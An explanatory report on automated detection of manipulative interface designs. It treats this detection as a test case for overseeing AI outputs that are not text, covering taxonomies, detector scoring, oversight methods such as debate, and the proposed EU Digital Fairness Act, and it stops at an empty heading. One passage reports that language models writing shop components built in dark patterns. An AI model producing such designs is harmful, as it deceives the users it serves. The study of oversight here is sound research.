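# Automated Detection of Dark Patterns as a Test Case for Overseeing Nonverbal AI Outputs

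## Dark patterns and the problem of overseeing outputs that are not text

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, deceives or coerces people into choices they might not make if informed and free to choose. Examples include a fee that appears only on the last page of a checkout and a membership that people can start with one click but cancel only by phone. Harry Brignull, a design practitioner, coined the term in 2010, and by 2022 it had entered European Union and Californian law. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors, which are automated systems that flag dark patterns. Some analyze a page's text or code, while others analyze screenshots or records of someone using the site.

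Most research on supervising AI systems deals with answers in words, but AI systems also produce web pages, charts and whole applications. These outputs are nonverbal, meaning that their effect depends on layout, images, structure or sequence as well as on wording, so one can be harmful without containing an objectionable sentence. Dark pattern detection is relevant to this problem in AI safety because people have spent years trying to detect such harm automatically and have measured how well they did.

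### Definition and strategies

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines dark patterns as interface designs that "benefit an online service by coercing, steering, or deceiving users" into decisions they might not make "if fully informed and capable of selecting alternatives". A detector cannot observe what users would have chosen under those conditions, but it can look for designs that people have already judged to have that effect. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applies the term regardless of the designer's intent, so a page can qualify even if its author, human or machine, did not plan to manipulate anyone.

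Gray and colleagues merged ten academic and regulatory taxonomies (a taxonomy is a list of types with definitions, used for labelling) into one scheme. At the top stand five broad strategies:

- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed the user's mind. A florist's site adds a $3.99 greeting card to the basket of a shopper who asked for none.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. A shopping cart has no control for removing an item.
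- Interface interference favours some choices over others through presentation. The option to refuse marketing emails is grey, as if disabled, although it works.
- Forced action demands something extra before the user can go on. A shop requires an account before visitors can look at its products.
- Social engineering plays on social pressure and common biases. A 60-minute countdown runs out and the offer is still there.

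Mathur and colleagues found all of these except the cart on live shopping sites. The cart example comes from *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which had language models write 1,080 shop components and found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of them. The grey opt-out is a static pattern, visible on one screen. The countdown is a dynamic pattern, which someone can recognize as dishonest only by waiting for it to finish.

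### One page, four kinds of evidence

On a hypothetical subscription page for a video service, a pre-ticked box under the price adds device insurance for a few dollars a month. A wide, bright button is labeled "Continue", and a small, pale "No thanks" link below it declines the offer. Members can cancel only by telephone, a condition that appears only in the terms.

Every part has a precedent in the data of Mathur and colleagues. One shop pre-selected a USB charger, another greyed out its opt-out, and a third told buyers they could "cancel anytime" while a PDF of terms required a call to customer service. In the ontology of Gray and colleagues the ticked box is a "bad default" and the unequal buttons a "false hierarchy", both forms of interface interference, while telephone cancellation is a "roach motel", a form of obstruction. (Mathur and colleagues would file the box under sneaking, so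 even an easy case admits two labels.)

How much of this a detector can find depends on what it receives.

| Evidence | Ticked box | Bright button, pale link | Telephone-only cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The offer, without the tick | Two labels of equal weight | Present only if the terms are included |
| DOM | The tick, as a recorded state | Colours and sizes, scattered through style rules | Absent from this page's code |
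| Screenshot | The tick, but not who made it | Plain to see | Absent from this screen |
| Interaction trace | The tick, before the user has touched anything | Plain to see if the trace keeps images | Present if the trace includes an attempt to cancel |

There is little wrong with the words alone. "Continue" and "No thanks" are polite, and the insurance might be a fair offer. Mathur and colleagues grouped pages by their text, so they call their count of dark patterns a lower bound. They list 25 cases of visual interference, but they found these only because they had already noticed the pages for their text.

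The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. A program can use it to check directly whether the box is ticked. Judging the buttons is harder. The program can calculate the contrast between the pale link and its background, but it must then decide whether the difference would sway anyone. An element in the tree may also lie underneath another one or far down the page.

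A screenshot is the natural evidence for that sort of inequality. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that uses only screenshots. One of its examples is an airline page where a large "Continue" overshadows a small "skip seat selection", so travellers may pay for a seat they could have been assigned free. But a screenshot of a ticked box doesn't show whether the site or the customer ticked it. Mansur and colleagues sorted dark patterns into 27 classes and aimed their detector at ten that leave distinct cues on a single screen. They note that it typically takes several screens to establish that a site has added unwanted goods to a basket.

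An interaction trace records the pages, clicks, forms and responses involved in carrying out a task. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) collected traces by having an AI agent go through the process Californians use to request their own personal information from data brokers. These traces included screenshots and page code as well as the sequence of steps, so this fourth kind of evidence can contain the other three. For the subscription page, only the trace shows both how easy it is to join and how hard it is to leave.

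A trace still records only one route. An agent that never tries to cancel will never find the telephone number, and an agent can miss information in its own trace. The agent that Sun and colleagues tested often overlooked disguised links and text inside collapsed sections, even though its underlying model received the screenshots.

### Scalable oversight and its reliance on text

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI outputs that are too many or too difficult for people to check unaided, such as a million machine-written shop pages on one platform or a proof beyond the reviewer's training. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the aim as letting a limited overseer evaluate and steer a more capable system with far fewer resources.

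Debate is among the best-known proposals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a version in which two AI players take turns making short statements about a question. A person then reads the transcript and picks the player who contributed the most true and useful statements. The central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the person assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. This saves effort, but it also means that the transcript has to include whatever matters about the output.

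Other oversight methods also lean toward text. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as splitting a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. Process supervision rewards the intermediate steps of a solution, and its good results come mainly from mathematics and code. In another approach, a model writes critiques for human reviewers. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), these critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the model sometimes invents problems.

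When a summary, program or proof contains an error, a critic can quote the faulty line and the reviewer can look it up. In the experiment behind *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants answered questions about a story by questioning a chatbot, and the instructions suggested asking for verbatim quotations and then searching the story to make sure they were real. But quoting "No thanks" from a subscription page doesn't show that the page uses a dark pattern, because the problem is how pale the words are and what appears above them.

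This research has used images from early on. *AI safety via debate* (2018) reports an experiment in which two agents argued over a handwritten digit by each revealing three pixels to a judge that never saw the whole image. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with pixels chosen in debate. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, argue about images before a judge that read only their arguments. Debate outperformed the individual models on several tasks.

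So a text-only overseer can judge visual matters if someone who can see them describes the relevant facts. Dark patterns make this condition harder to meet. Both experiments began with a definite question, such as which digit the picture showed, but the overseer of a subscription page isn't given a question about the colour of one link. A judge who cannot see the page can assess a pre-ticked box once a debater has mentioned it, but it is harder to notice the box in the first place.

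The obvious remedy is to show the page to the judge (a detector made by prompting a general-purpose AI model to assess an output), but the judge may make little use of the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5% on one benchmark. It proposes altering the image while holding the text fixed, to test whether the verdict depends on the image. For the subscription page, that would mean making "No thanks" as bold as "Continue" and asking the judge again. As the paper's title hints, an unchanged verdict could mean either that the judge disregarded the image or that it failed to perceive the edit.

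### Why dark patterns make a useful test

Dark patterns let researchers study nonverbal oversight on real examples instead of invented ones. Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping websites, or 11.1% of them. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 5,561 labelled instances in four datasets, although these cover only 30 of the 68 types in its taxonomy.

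The harm also often lies in how the page is arranged. A designer could make the page fair by unticking the insurance box, giving the two buttons equal weight and putting a cancel control in the account menu, while changing hardly any of the words. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns of a related problem in debate, where the framing of evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it even if every report is accurate.

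Many dark patterns are verbal, and existing counts are weighted towards them. Low-stock messages, countdown timers and notices of other shoppers' activity make up nearly three quarters of the instances that Mathur and colleagues found, and a system could detect those well without analysing layout. Only the patterns that depend on presentation or sequence properly test nonverbal oversight.

Dark patterns also test the "too many" half of scalable oversight better than the "too difficult" half. An expert who examines the subscription page can usually say what is wrong with it, which makes labelling possible, but this may not hold for the outputs of much more capable systems. Dark patterns do test difficulty to some extent. Mansur and colleagues note that an earlier study of mobile apps found that most users could not recognise the dark patterns in them.

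### How researchers score a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its results with ground truth, the labels people gave the same items. The base rate is the share of examined items that contain a real case, so if 100 of 1,000 pages contain a dark pattern, the base rate is 10%.

| | Dark pattern present | None present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the page | 80 | 90 | 170 |
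| Detector passes the page | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It comes to 0.59 here and is always closer to the lower of the two. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%, which is misleadingly high because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

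Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same detector runs on 500 pages with dark patterns and 500 without, still catching 80% of the former and wrongly flagging 10% of the latter, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones. Its precision rises from 47% to 89%, although the detector itself has not improved.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The detector in the table and the human agree on 89% of pages. Two labellers who flagged pages at random, at the same rates of 17% and 10%, would agree on 76.4%, so kappa is 0.126 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.53.

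Researchers more often use kappa to measure agreement between people, because experts differ over borderline designs. The two labellers in the study by Sun and colleagues had a kappa of 0.52 on the first 20 websites, discussed their disagreements, and reached 0.74 on the next 20. Some of the errors later attributed to a detector may therefore reflect uncertainty in the labels.

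## Who decides what counts as a dark pattern

People supply a detector's ground-truth labels, and they can judge the same screen by at least four standards: the designer's intent, the interface's form, its effect on users, and its legality. Annotators mostly judge form because they can check it by looking. Judging intent, effect or legality requires evidence from outside the screen, and that evidence sometimes leads to a different label.

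### Four standards for one screen

Requiring an intent to deceive fits the everyday idea of a trick. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners about work in and around European Union regulators. One of them, a data protection official, said the intention to mislead must be "striking" before a design counts as a dark pattern. But a page rarely shows what its designer wanted. Small businesses also sometimes install dark patterns without knowing it, because the designs come ready-made from outside suppliers, who may or may not intend to deceive. Gray and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving intent out of their definition.

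An annotator who judges by form checks whether the interface matches a description of a dark pattern, such as a box that is already ticked or a link for declining that is paler than the button for accepting. This standard takes little effort to apply and is repeatable, because two annotators can check the same features in the same screenshot. However, the descriptions also fit harmless designs. Most web pages make one button brighter than the others, often just to help people find it.

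The effect on users comes closest to the definition by Mathur and colleagues. A researcher can measure it by randomly showing each visitor one of two versions of a page. If 60% accept with a bright button and 50% with a plain one, the bright colour has raised acceptance by ten percentage points. Someone still has to decide how large a shift is too large, and which version counts as neutral. One consumer protection official told Rossi and Parkin about using consumer surveys, and tests of bodily responses such as stress, to help judge whether an interface is manipulative. Nobody could run such studies for each of the thousands of pages in a training set.

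A design is illegal only if it breaches a specific provision in a specific jurisdiction. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be an "unambiguous indication" of what the user wants, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a pre-ticked consent box doesn't meet that requirement. Many other designs have no such ruling. A manipulative page may also be lawful, and a shop may break the law without manipulating anyone, for example by omitting a legally required postal address.

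### Three hard cases

A cookie banner might have a bright green "Accept" button beside a grey "Reject" button of the same size. An annotator who looks for unequal colours would call this a false hierarchy, while one who looks for unequal sizes or extra clicks would pass it. The designer may have wanted more people to consent, or may have just used the company's usual button colour. An experiment could test whether the green affects what people choose, but the result might not hold for every audience. One practitioner described users as "trained to accept", and people with that habit might press "Accept" whatever its colour. Rossi and Parkin give a missing "Reject" button as an example of the clear cases that software can match to a legal violation. This banner has the button, so an investigator would have to build a case on colour alone.

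A detector cannot tell a true low-stock notice from a false one by its appearance, since "Only 2 left" looks the same either way. Anyone labelling by form has to flag both notices or neither. The true notice may hurry buyers as much as the false one, so researchers who measured only purchases would class it as a dark pattern too. Yet a shopper who knows the real stock level is better informed, and the definition by Mathur and colleagues refers to what informed people would choose. Legality may also depend on whether the notice is true. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that a new EU proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out. The evidence is in the shop's inventory system. According to Rossi and Parkin, a tool cannot verify a low-stock message by itself, and regulators may have to question or audit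 the business.

In the third case, a data broker asks anyone who requests their personal file to upload an identity document. This keeps strangers from getting the file, but it also deters some of the people entitled to it. The page's form fits forced action, because users must meet a demand before they can continue. A count of abandoned requests would include both impostors and genuine applicants who gave up. The company may want both security and fewer requests. A lawyer would probably ask whether a lighter check, such as a message to an email address the broker already holds, would have been enough, and the answer depends partly on how sensitive the file is. Careful labellers could therefore label this page differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

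In cases like these, annotators disagree about the standard itself, so more labellers or better training would not settle them. A dataset could have separate columns for form, whether a claim is true, and legal status. With a single "dark pattern" column, each annotator combines the three without recording how.

### How the taxonomy changes the labels

Annotators who agree to label by form still need a list of forms. Rossi and Parkin call the field's vocabulary "highly diversified, at times messy", because researchers wrote separate lists for video games, shops, voice interfaces and household devices. Later authors built unified lists, some to train detectors. These lists still differ in size, from 27 types for Mansur and colleagues to 68 for Li and colleagues, and in how they classify the same design. For example, the pre-ticked insurance box is interface interference in one scheme and sneaking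 in another. Two annotators using these different schemes would agree that every such box is a dark pattern but disagree about its type.

Merging the two categories removes this disagreement without changing anyone's view of the page, but it also removes information. Gray and colleagues' "interface interference" covers both a pre-ticked consent box, which a court has ruled out, and a pale "Reject" button, which leaves a lawyer much more to prove. An investigator who receives only the merged label doesn't know which to expect.

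Dropping a category can change a detector's score even more directly. The detector in the earlier worked example flagged 170 of 1,000 pages, and 80 of those flags were correct. Suppose 30 of the 90 wrong flags were on low-stock notices, which the taxonomy had left out. If the researchers add that category and relabel the pages, 110 of the 170 flags become correct, and precision rises from 47% to 65% even though the detector's output hasn't changed. Recall rises from 80% to 85%, provided the detector missed no other low-stock notices.

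Leaving out a type that a detector never finds also raises its recall. Mansur and colleagues had good reason to aim at only ten of their classes, but recall on those ten does not estimate recall on all 27. Similarly, no one can use the datasets that Li and colleagues examined to measure how well a detector handles the 38 types missing from them.

### What agreement between experts allows a score to mean

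Published kappa values for agreement between labellers vary a good deal. Labellers of the dataset for AutoBot, a detector that works from screenshots, reached 0.89. In the data-broker audit by Sun and colleagues, kappa was 0.52 before discussion and 0.74 after it.

These values put detector scores in perspective. Suppose two experts each flag the same share of pages, *p*, and a researcher scores one expert as if that person were a detector, using the other's labels as ground truth. Precision and recall are then equal, and

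F1 = κ + (1 − κ) × *p*

where κ is Cohen's kappa. The table applies the formula to the three published values, with invented base rates of 10% and 50%.

| Kappa between experts | F1 of one expert against the other, 10% of pages flagged | The same, 50% of pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Whether a detector's F1 score is impressive or mediocre depends on how closely experts agree on the labels. If 10% of pages contain a dark pattern, a detector with an F1 of 0.75 against one expert's labels matches them much better than a second expert would if the two experts agreed at a kappa of 0.52, but clearly worse if they agreed at 0.89.

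The expert's score is a reference point that a detector may exceed. A detector may do so by learning the habits of the person who labelled its training data, which makes it more like that person without making it more correct. It may also do so by being more accurate. If experts disagree mainly through careless slips, the combined judgment of several is more reliable than any one expert's, and a good detector could come closer to it than a single expert does.

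Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 0.89 and the data-broker figures. Screenshot labellers judge what is visible on one screen, while labellers of data-request processes have to judge a route through several pages, including whether a link is hidden or just badly placed and whether an identity check is excessive. Kappa also depends on how many categories the labellers use and how common each one is, so the higher figure doesn't show that AutoBot's labellers were more skilled.

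The rise in agreement within the audit also has more than one possible explanation. Discussion can clarify a vague definition, such as whether text in a collapsed section counts as hidden, but it can also lead one labeller to adopt the other's opinion. The two figures come from different sets of 20 websites, so the second set may have been easier, and with so few sites a handful of changed verdicts would move kappa noticeably. A third expert who had missed the discussion would provide a better test. If that expert agreed with the pair no more than the pair had first agreed with each other, the discussion would have produced a convention that only the two of them shared.

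When Rossi and Parkin analysed their own interviews, they sometimes kept both of their readings of a passage if the readings reflected different stakeholders' perspectives. The ground truth for a detector usually has only one answer per item, so real disagreement is lost before the detector is scored.

In one of their interviews, a consumer protection official described testing a language-model tool that "found more [possible] dark patterns than humans" on a set of websites. The staff rejected some of its suggestions but thought many were worth considering. A benchmark that used the staff's original labels as ground truth would have counted all the extra flags as false alarms, including those the staff thought worth considering.

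### What investigators need

Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine practitioners between January and April 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Three worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation. All had direct experience of detecting dark patterns. The researchers showed them three kinds of tool: public "walls of shame" to which anyone can add examples, machine-learning systems that search websites by fixed rules, and tools based on large language models. The sample was small, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts and recommendations. But few people do this work, and the group included both lawyers and tool builders.

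Detection is a small part of the process these practitioners described. An agency may collect data from thousands of websites, screen them for likely problems, gather more evidence on a few, establish a violation, and then write to the company or fine it. Some agencies check later that the old design hasn't come back. Staff are scarce at every stage, and one official said regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years".

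A fairly inaccurate detector can still help with screening, because investigators use its flags only to decide where to look. Later, the evidence has to survive a legal challenge, so investigators want time-stamped screenshots or recordings, a traceable account of how the tool reached its result, and preferably open-source code that others can inspect. Rossi and Parkin found that academic tools for collecting web data usually omit time stamps. The two detectors they reviewed that were built on large language models used proprietary models, which makes it harder to verify results and keep case files confidential.

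The practitioners saw little value in detectors that cover many types of dark pattern. Agencies usually run campaigns against one practice or one sector, so a detector for dozens of types may fit none of their cases. One official also worried that agencies would pursue certain practices only because "some tools may be easier to build than others". If software recognises the wording of a countdown more easily than a misleading layout, for example, agencies could come to focus on verbal patterns over nonverbal ones.

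Detectors flag screens that appear to match a research taxonomy, whereas investigators assess whether a screen breaks the law. The practitioner from the business described the goal as a "black and white answer" on whether a particular screen violates a particular article of law. A taxonomy match doesn't provide that answer, because legal definitions have their own elements.

Investigators may also need facts that the interface doesn't show. To learn whether a countdown restarts by itself, they may have to read the page's code. Other evidence comes from written requests or unannounced inspections, and proving who owns a website can require a certified document from a registry. A person must then make the decision. None of the nine believed that legal proceedings could rest on automated tools alone. Rossi and Parkin quote a similar warning from Bouhoula and colleagues, whose system checks cookie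 notices for compliance, that someone must confirm each violation by hand because of the risk of false positives.

An automated flag is closer to a legal finding for some designs than for others. Software can compare a contract clause with clauses that courts have already judged unfair, or check a cookie banner for a "Reject" button. Rossi and Parkin therefore recommend that researchers map dark patterns to the case law of each jurisdiction. They found no searchable library that links data protection fines to types of dark pattern.

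### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

A law that names specific designs would also shorten that distance. The European Commission proposed one, the *Digital Fairness Act*, on 11 November 2026. Its explanatory memorandum refers to an earlier evaluation of EU consumer law, which found gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affect consumers and businesses. The act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, carry over its substance and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing and other practices. It would also apply directly, replacing the 27 national regimes that put the directive into effect.

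Under Article 10's general prohibition, traders could not design, organise or operate an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with the Digital Services Act, an EU law already in force. That law has similar wording but applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

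The proposal would also blacklist ten designs, in Part III of its first annex, as unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false low-stock claims and pre-ticked add-ons. The Commission could extend or modify the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the law.

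The general prohibition depends on a design's likely effect, and its wording doesn't require proof of intent or a measured change in behaviour. The blacklist depends mainly on a design's form, although an entry such as false low-stock claims also depends on whether stock is really low. On the subscription page from the previous section, the ticked insurance box would probably fall under the blacklist, while the pale "No thanks" link seems to fit the general prohibition better. Telephone-only cancellation would fall under separate rules on subscriptions, which according to Stanciuc would require online cancellation in a few clicks.

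None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires so much redesign. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the Union.

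Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues for the blacklist because it sets clear boundaries. Consumer law often prohibits these designs already, but regulators have had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the designs have kept spreading. Rossi and Parkin's findings support this argument. They report that matching designs to violations works best where consumer law has a blacklist and settled cases.

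A list covers only the practices its drafters thought of. In a policy brief before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026) recommended widening the general clause of the 2005 directive instead. The directive's definition of commercial practices would cover all the designs and interactions people encounter online, and exploiting their digital vulnerability would explicitly breach a trader's duty of professional diligence. Such a broad clause could cover unlisted designs, but the regulator would have to argue each case. The Commission has chosen to combine a general prohibition with a list it can update. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the updating power and want it to cover the entire blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute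 over whether new outright bans are an essential part of the law, because essential parts have to go through the legislature.

Other critics think the proposal demands too little. For addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, it would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through repeated choices. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also finds the proposal too soft on addictive design, personalised advertising and unwanted email. Retailers' associations worry instead that it will demand too much. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they ask legislators to focus on enforcement and real gaps in the law, without adding burdens for businesses that already comply.

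Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück and one of the experts in *Digitalregeln*, broadly supports the proposal, which he calls the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. Under the proposal, a free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly confirmed it at the end. His main criticism is that this requirement would not apply to a trial that costs one euro, an example of how a precise rule can miss a close variant.

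## Classifiers that read words, page code and screen cues

Specialised detectors mostly search for fixed features. Their builders decide which words, code or visual cues matter, then write or train a program to find them. Such a program can miss a close variant of what it was built to find, much as a precise legal rule can. Later systems still use many of the same components, including text recognition, button comparison and icon detection.

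### Sorting the text of 11,000 shops

The crawl by Mathur and colleagues helped experts search for dark patterns, but its software never decided by itself that something was one. The researchers began with 361,102 popular websites, used a commercial service to pick out the shops, and kept the 19,455 in English. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, then found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of these sites. On each page it tried to act like a buyer by choosing a size or colour, putting the product in the cart, opening the cart and going to the checkout, but it never paid. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

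The crawler cut each page into segments, small visible blocks of text such as a stock notice or a button label, and collected about 13 million of them. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 2 left" and "Only 7 left" became identical, and removed duplicates, leaving about 1.3 million. They then turned each segment into a bag of words, a count of each word it contains that ignores word order. A clustering algorithm sorted segments with similar counts into 10,277 groups.

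One researcher then manually scanned all the groups and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers examined 200 of these, looking at screenshots and visiting the sites for context, and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. After the team resolved the disagreements, one researcher examined the remaining groups. This division of labour is a simple form of scalable oversight, because the software reduced 13 million segments to a number that one person could read.

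The crawler saved each segment's position and colours, but the clustering ignored them. The hypothetical subscription page has a bright "Continue" button and a pale "No thanks" link. The clustering would group that link with every other "No thanks", whatever its size or colour. Mathur and colleagues propose adding style and colour to the clustering as a possible remedy.

The researchers could not tell from the wording alone whether a countdown timer was deceptive, so their crawler revisited sites with timers every four hours for five days, and they joined the screenshots into videos. They found that 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive because either the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer remained available after the timer ran out.

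### Classifying snippets

In *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022) used this collection to train fully automatic classifiers. Removing entries with missing or duplicate text left 1,178 dark pattern snippets. They gathered 14,208 other snippets from the same shops, such as "International Shipping Policy", and drew 1,178 of them at random so that half the dataset was dark patterns. They tested each model by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth until every fifth had served as the test set.

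RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached an F1 of 0.966 in its base version and 0.975 in its large version. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.960 using bags of words, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to separate the two kinds of snippet.

In *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues retrained the classifiers, reaching a best F1 of 0.969, and used two methods to identify the words that influenced the output. LIME fits a simpler model that approximates the classifier's output for a given text and shows which words it relies on. SHAP scores each word by its average effect on the output when words are added in different orders. High-scoring terms included "selling", "low", "few", "last", "limited" and "purchased". The researchers sorted the influential terms into four themes: fear of missing out, popularity, urgency and special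 offers.

"Yes" and "no" were also among the five highest-scoring terms, probably because many dark pattern snippets shame people who decline, as in "No thanks, I like paying full price". The classifier might therefore flag the polite "No thanks" on the subscription page, but it would then also flag the same words on a fair page with two equal buttons. Better training can't fix this, because any program that receives only the wording has to give the same answer for two pages with the same wording.

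Telephone cancellation is a better target for a text classifier. Yada and colleagues illustrate obstruction with a shop that tells members to call or email to cancel, and a classifier could learn to recognise such sentences. But it would have few examples, since the crawl found only 31 services that were hard to cancel.

The snippets also made the test fairly easy. Most of the harmless examples the researchers print cover different subjects from the dark patterns, so the classifier rarely had to tell a manipulative message from an honest one on the same subject. Many shops get their notices from the same suppliers, so near-copies may have appeared in both the training and test data. The even split between dark patterns and harmless snippets also raised precision. If the large RoBERTa model made errors at the same rates on all 14,208 harmless snippets, it would raise about 220 false alarms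 alongside 1,140 correct flags, and its precision would fall from 98% to 84%.

### What a program can find in page code

A program with access to the DOM can check whether the insurance box is ticked and, if it is a standard checkbox, whether it started out ticked in the page's code. It can also read each element's final colour, size, position and opacity after the browser applies all the style rules.

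A page's code sometimes reveals that a message is false when the screen does not. Mathur and colleagues inspected the code behind messages about other shoppers' activity and found 29 deceptive ones. Most of the sites that showed them generated the messages at random, for example by picking a random number of people "currently viewing" a product. The researchers could check only messages that the browser generated. If a shop's server sent a finished number, they could not tell whether it was true.

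Hausner and Gertz (2021), in *Dark Patterns in the Interaction with Cookie Banners*, describe a program that searches the DOM for elements with certain keywords, then examines the larger blocks around them until it finds a likely cookie banner. A classifier trained on button texts identifies which button accepts cookies and which rejects them. The program then compares the style information for both and reports a problem if they look too dissimilar. The researchers extracted about 2,800 banners from more than 4,000 German websites. They write that the program reliably identifies unequal choices, but they illustrate this with a single site and give no accuracy score. With different keywords, the same method could probably find the unequal buttons on the subscription page.

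Generated or obfuscated code makes even the simple checks unreliable. Many sites build their own controls instead of using standard checkboxes. A toggle may be a rectangle that a script recolours when someone clicks it. The only record of its state may be a class name, a label that connects an element to its style rules. Build tools often shorten class names to meaningless strings that change with the next release. A rule that searches for ticked checkboxes finds nothing on such a page, even though a visitor can see that the switch is on. Sites can also put words inside images, where a search of the DOM's text will miss them.

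Hidden elements cause similar trouble. A designer can hide text by switching off its display, making it transparent, matching its colour to the background, moving it off the screen or covering it with something else. A program needs a separate test for each method and must then distinguish suspicious cases from ordinary ones, such as closed menus. Hausner and Gertz conclude that rules alone cannot cover the variety of web pages. They suggest training a neural network on the DOM's tree structure, so that it can process each element together with its neighbours, but they note that labelled examples are scarce because dark patterns are rare.

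### The cookie-banner experiment that its authors called a negative result

Soe, Santos and Slavkovik (2022), in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, tried to combine evidence from words, appearance and behaviour. They used an existing dataset of banners from 300 news websites in English or Scandinavian languages and described each banner by ten features. These included the banner's position, whether it blocked the site, whether the alternative to "accept" was the same kind of control, the number of words on the options page, and the number of clicks needed to reject everything. Two more features came from human reviewers' comments on how clear the options were and how well the site listed its cookies. The researchers used software to score how positive or negative these comments were.

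Two reviewers had labelled every banner for five broad categories. The researchers turned each pair of opinions into one of three labels: no dark pattern if neither reviewer saw one, possible if one did, and confirmed if both did. For each category, they trained gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors from those before it. They trained on two thirds of the banners and tested on the rest.

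| Category | Accuracy of the classifier | Share of banners with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging (repeated interruptions) | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| Sneaking | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| Forced action | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Interface interference | 57.0% | 45.3% |
| Obstruction | 50.0% | 43.0% |

The paper compares these results with random guessing among three labels, which would be right a third of the time. Always choosing the most common label is a harder standard to beat. If the test banners had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, that strategy would have beaten the classifier on nagging and come within three percentage points on forced action. (For interface interference, the paper's discussion gives a lower accuracy than its table, 53.5%.)

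Soe and colleagues call their work a negative result mainly because the method needed so much human help. Someone had to visit each banner and record features that software could not easily collect, and a person already looking at a banner might as well say whether it contains a dark pattern. The accuracy was also modest, and the labels were uncertain. In 121 of the 300 banners, only one of the two reviewers saw obstruction. The researchers also found that some of the features ranked most important statistically made little sense. For forced action, these were the two scores derived from reviewers' comments.

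On the subscription page, the method would identify "No thanks" as a link beside a button, which is useful evidence of unequal treatment. It has no feature for colour or a ticked box. It also would not count the steps needed to cancel a membership, because its click count covers only the rejection of cookies.

### Narrower rules and higher scores

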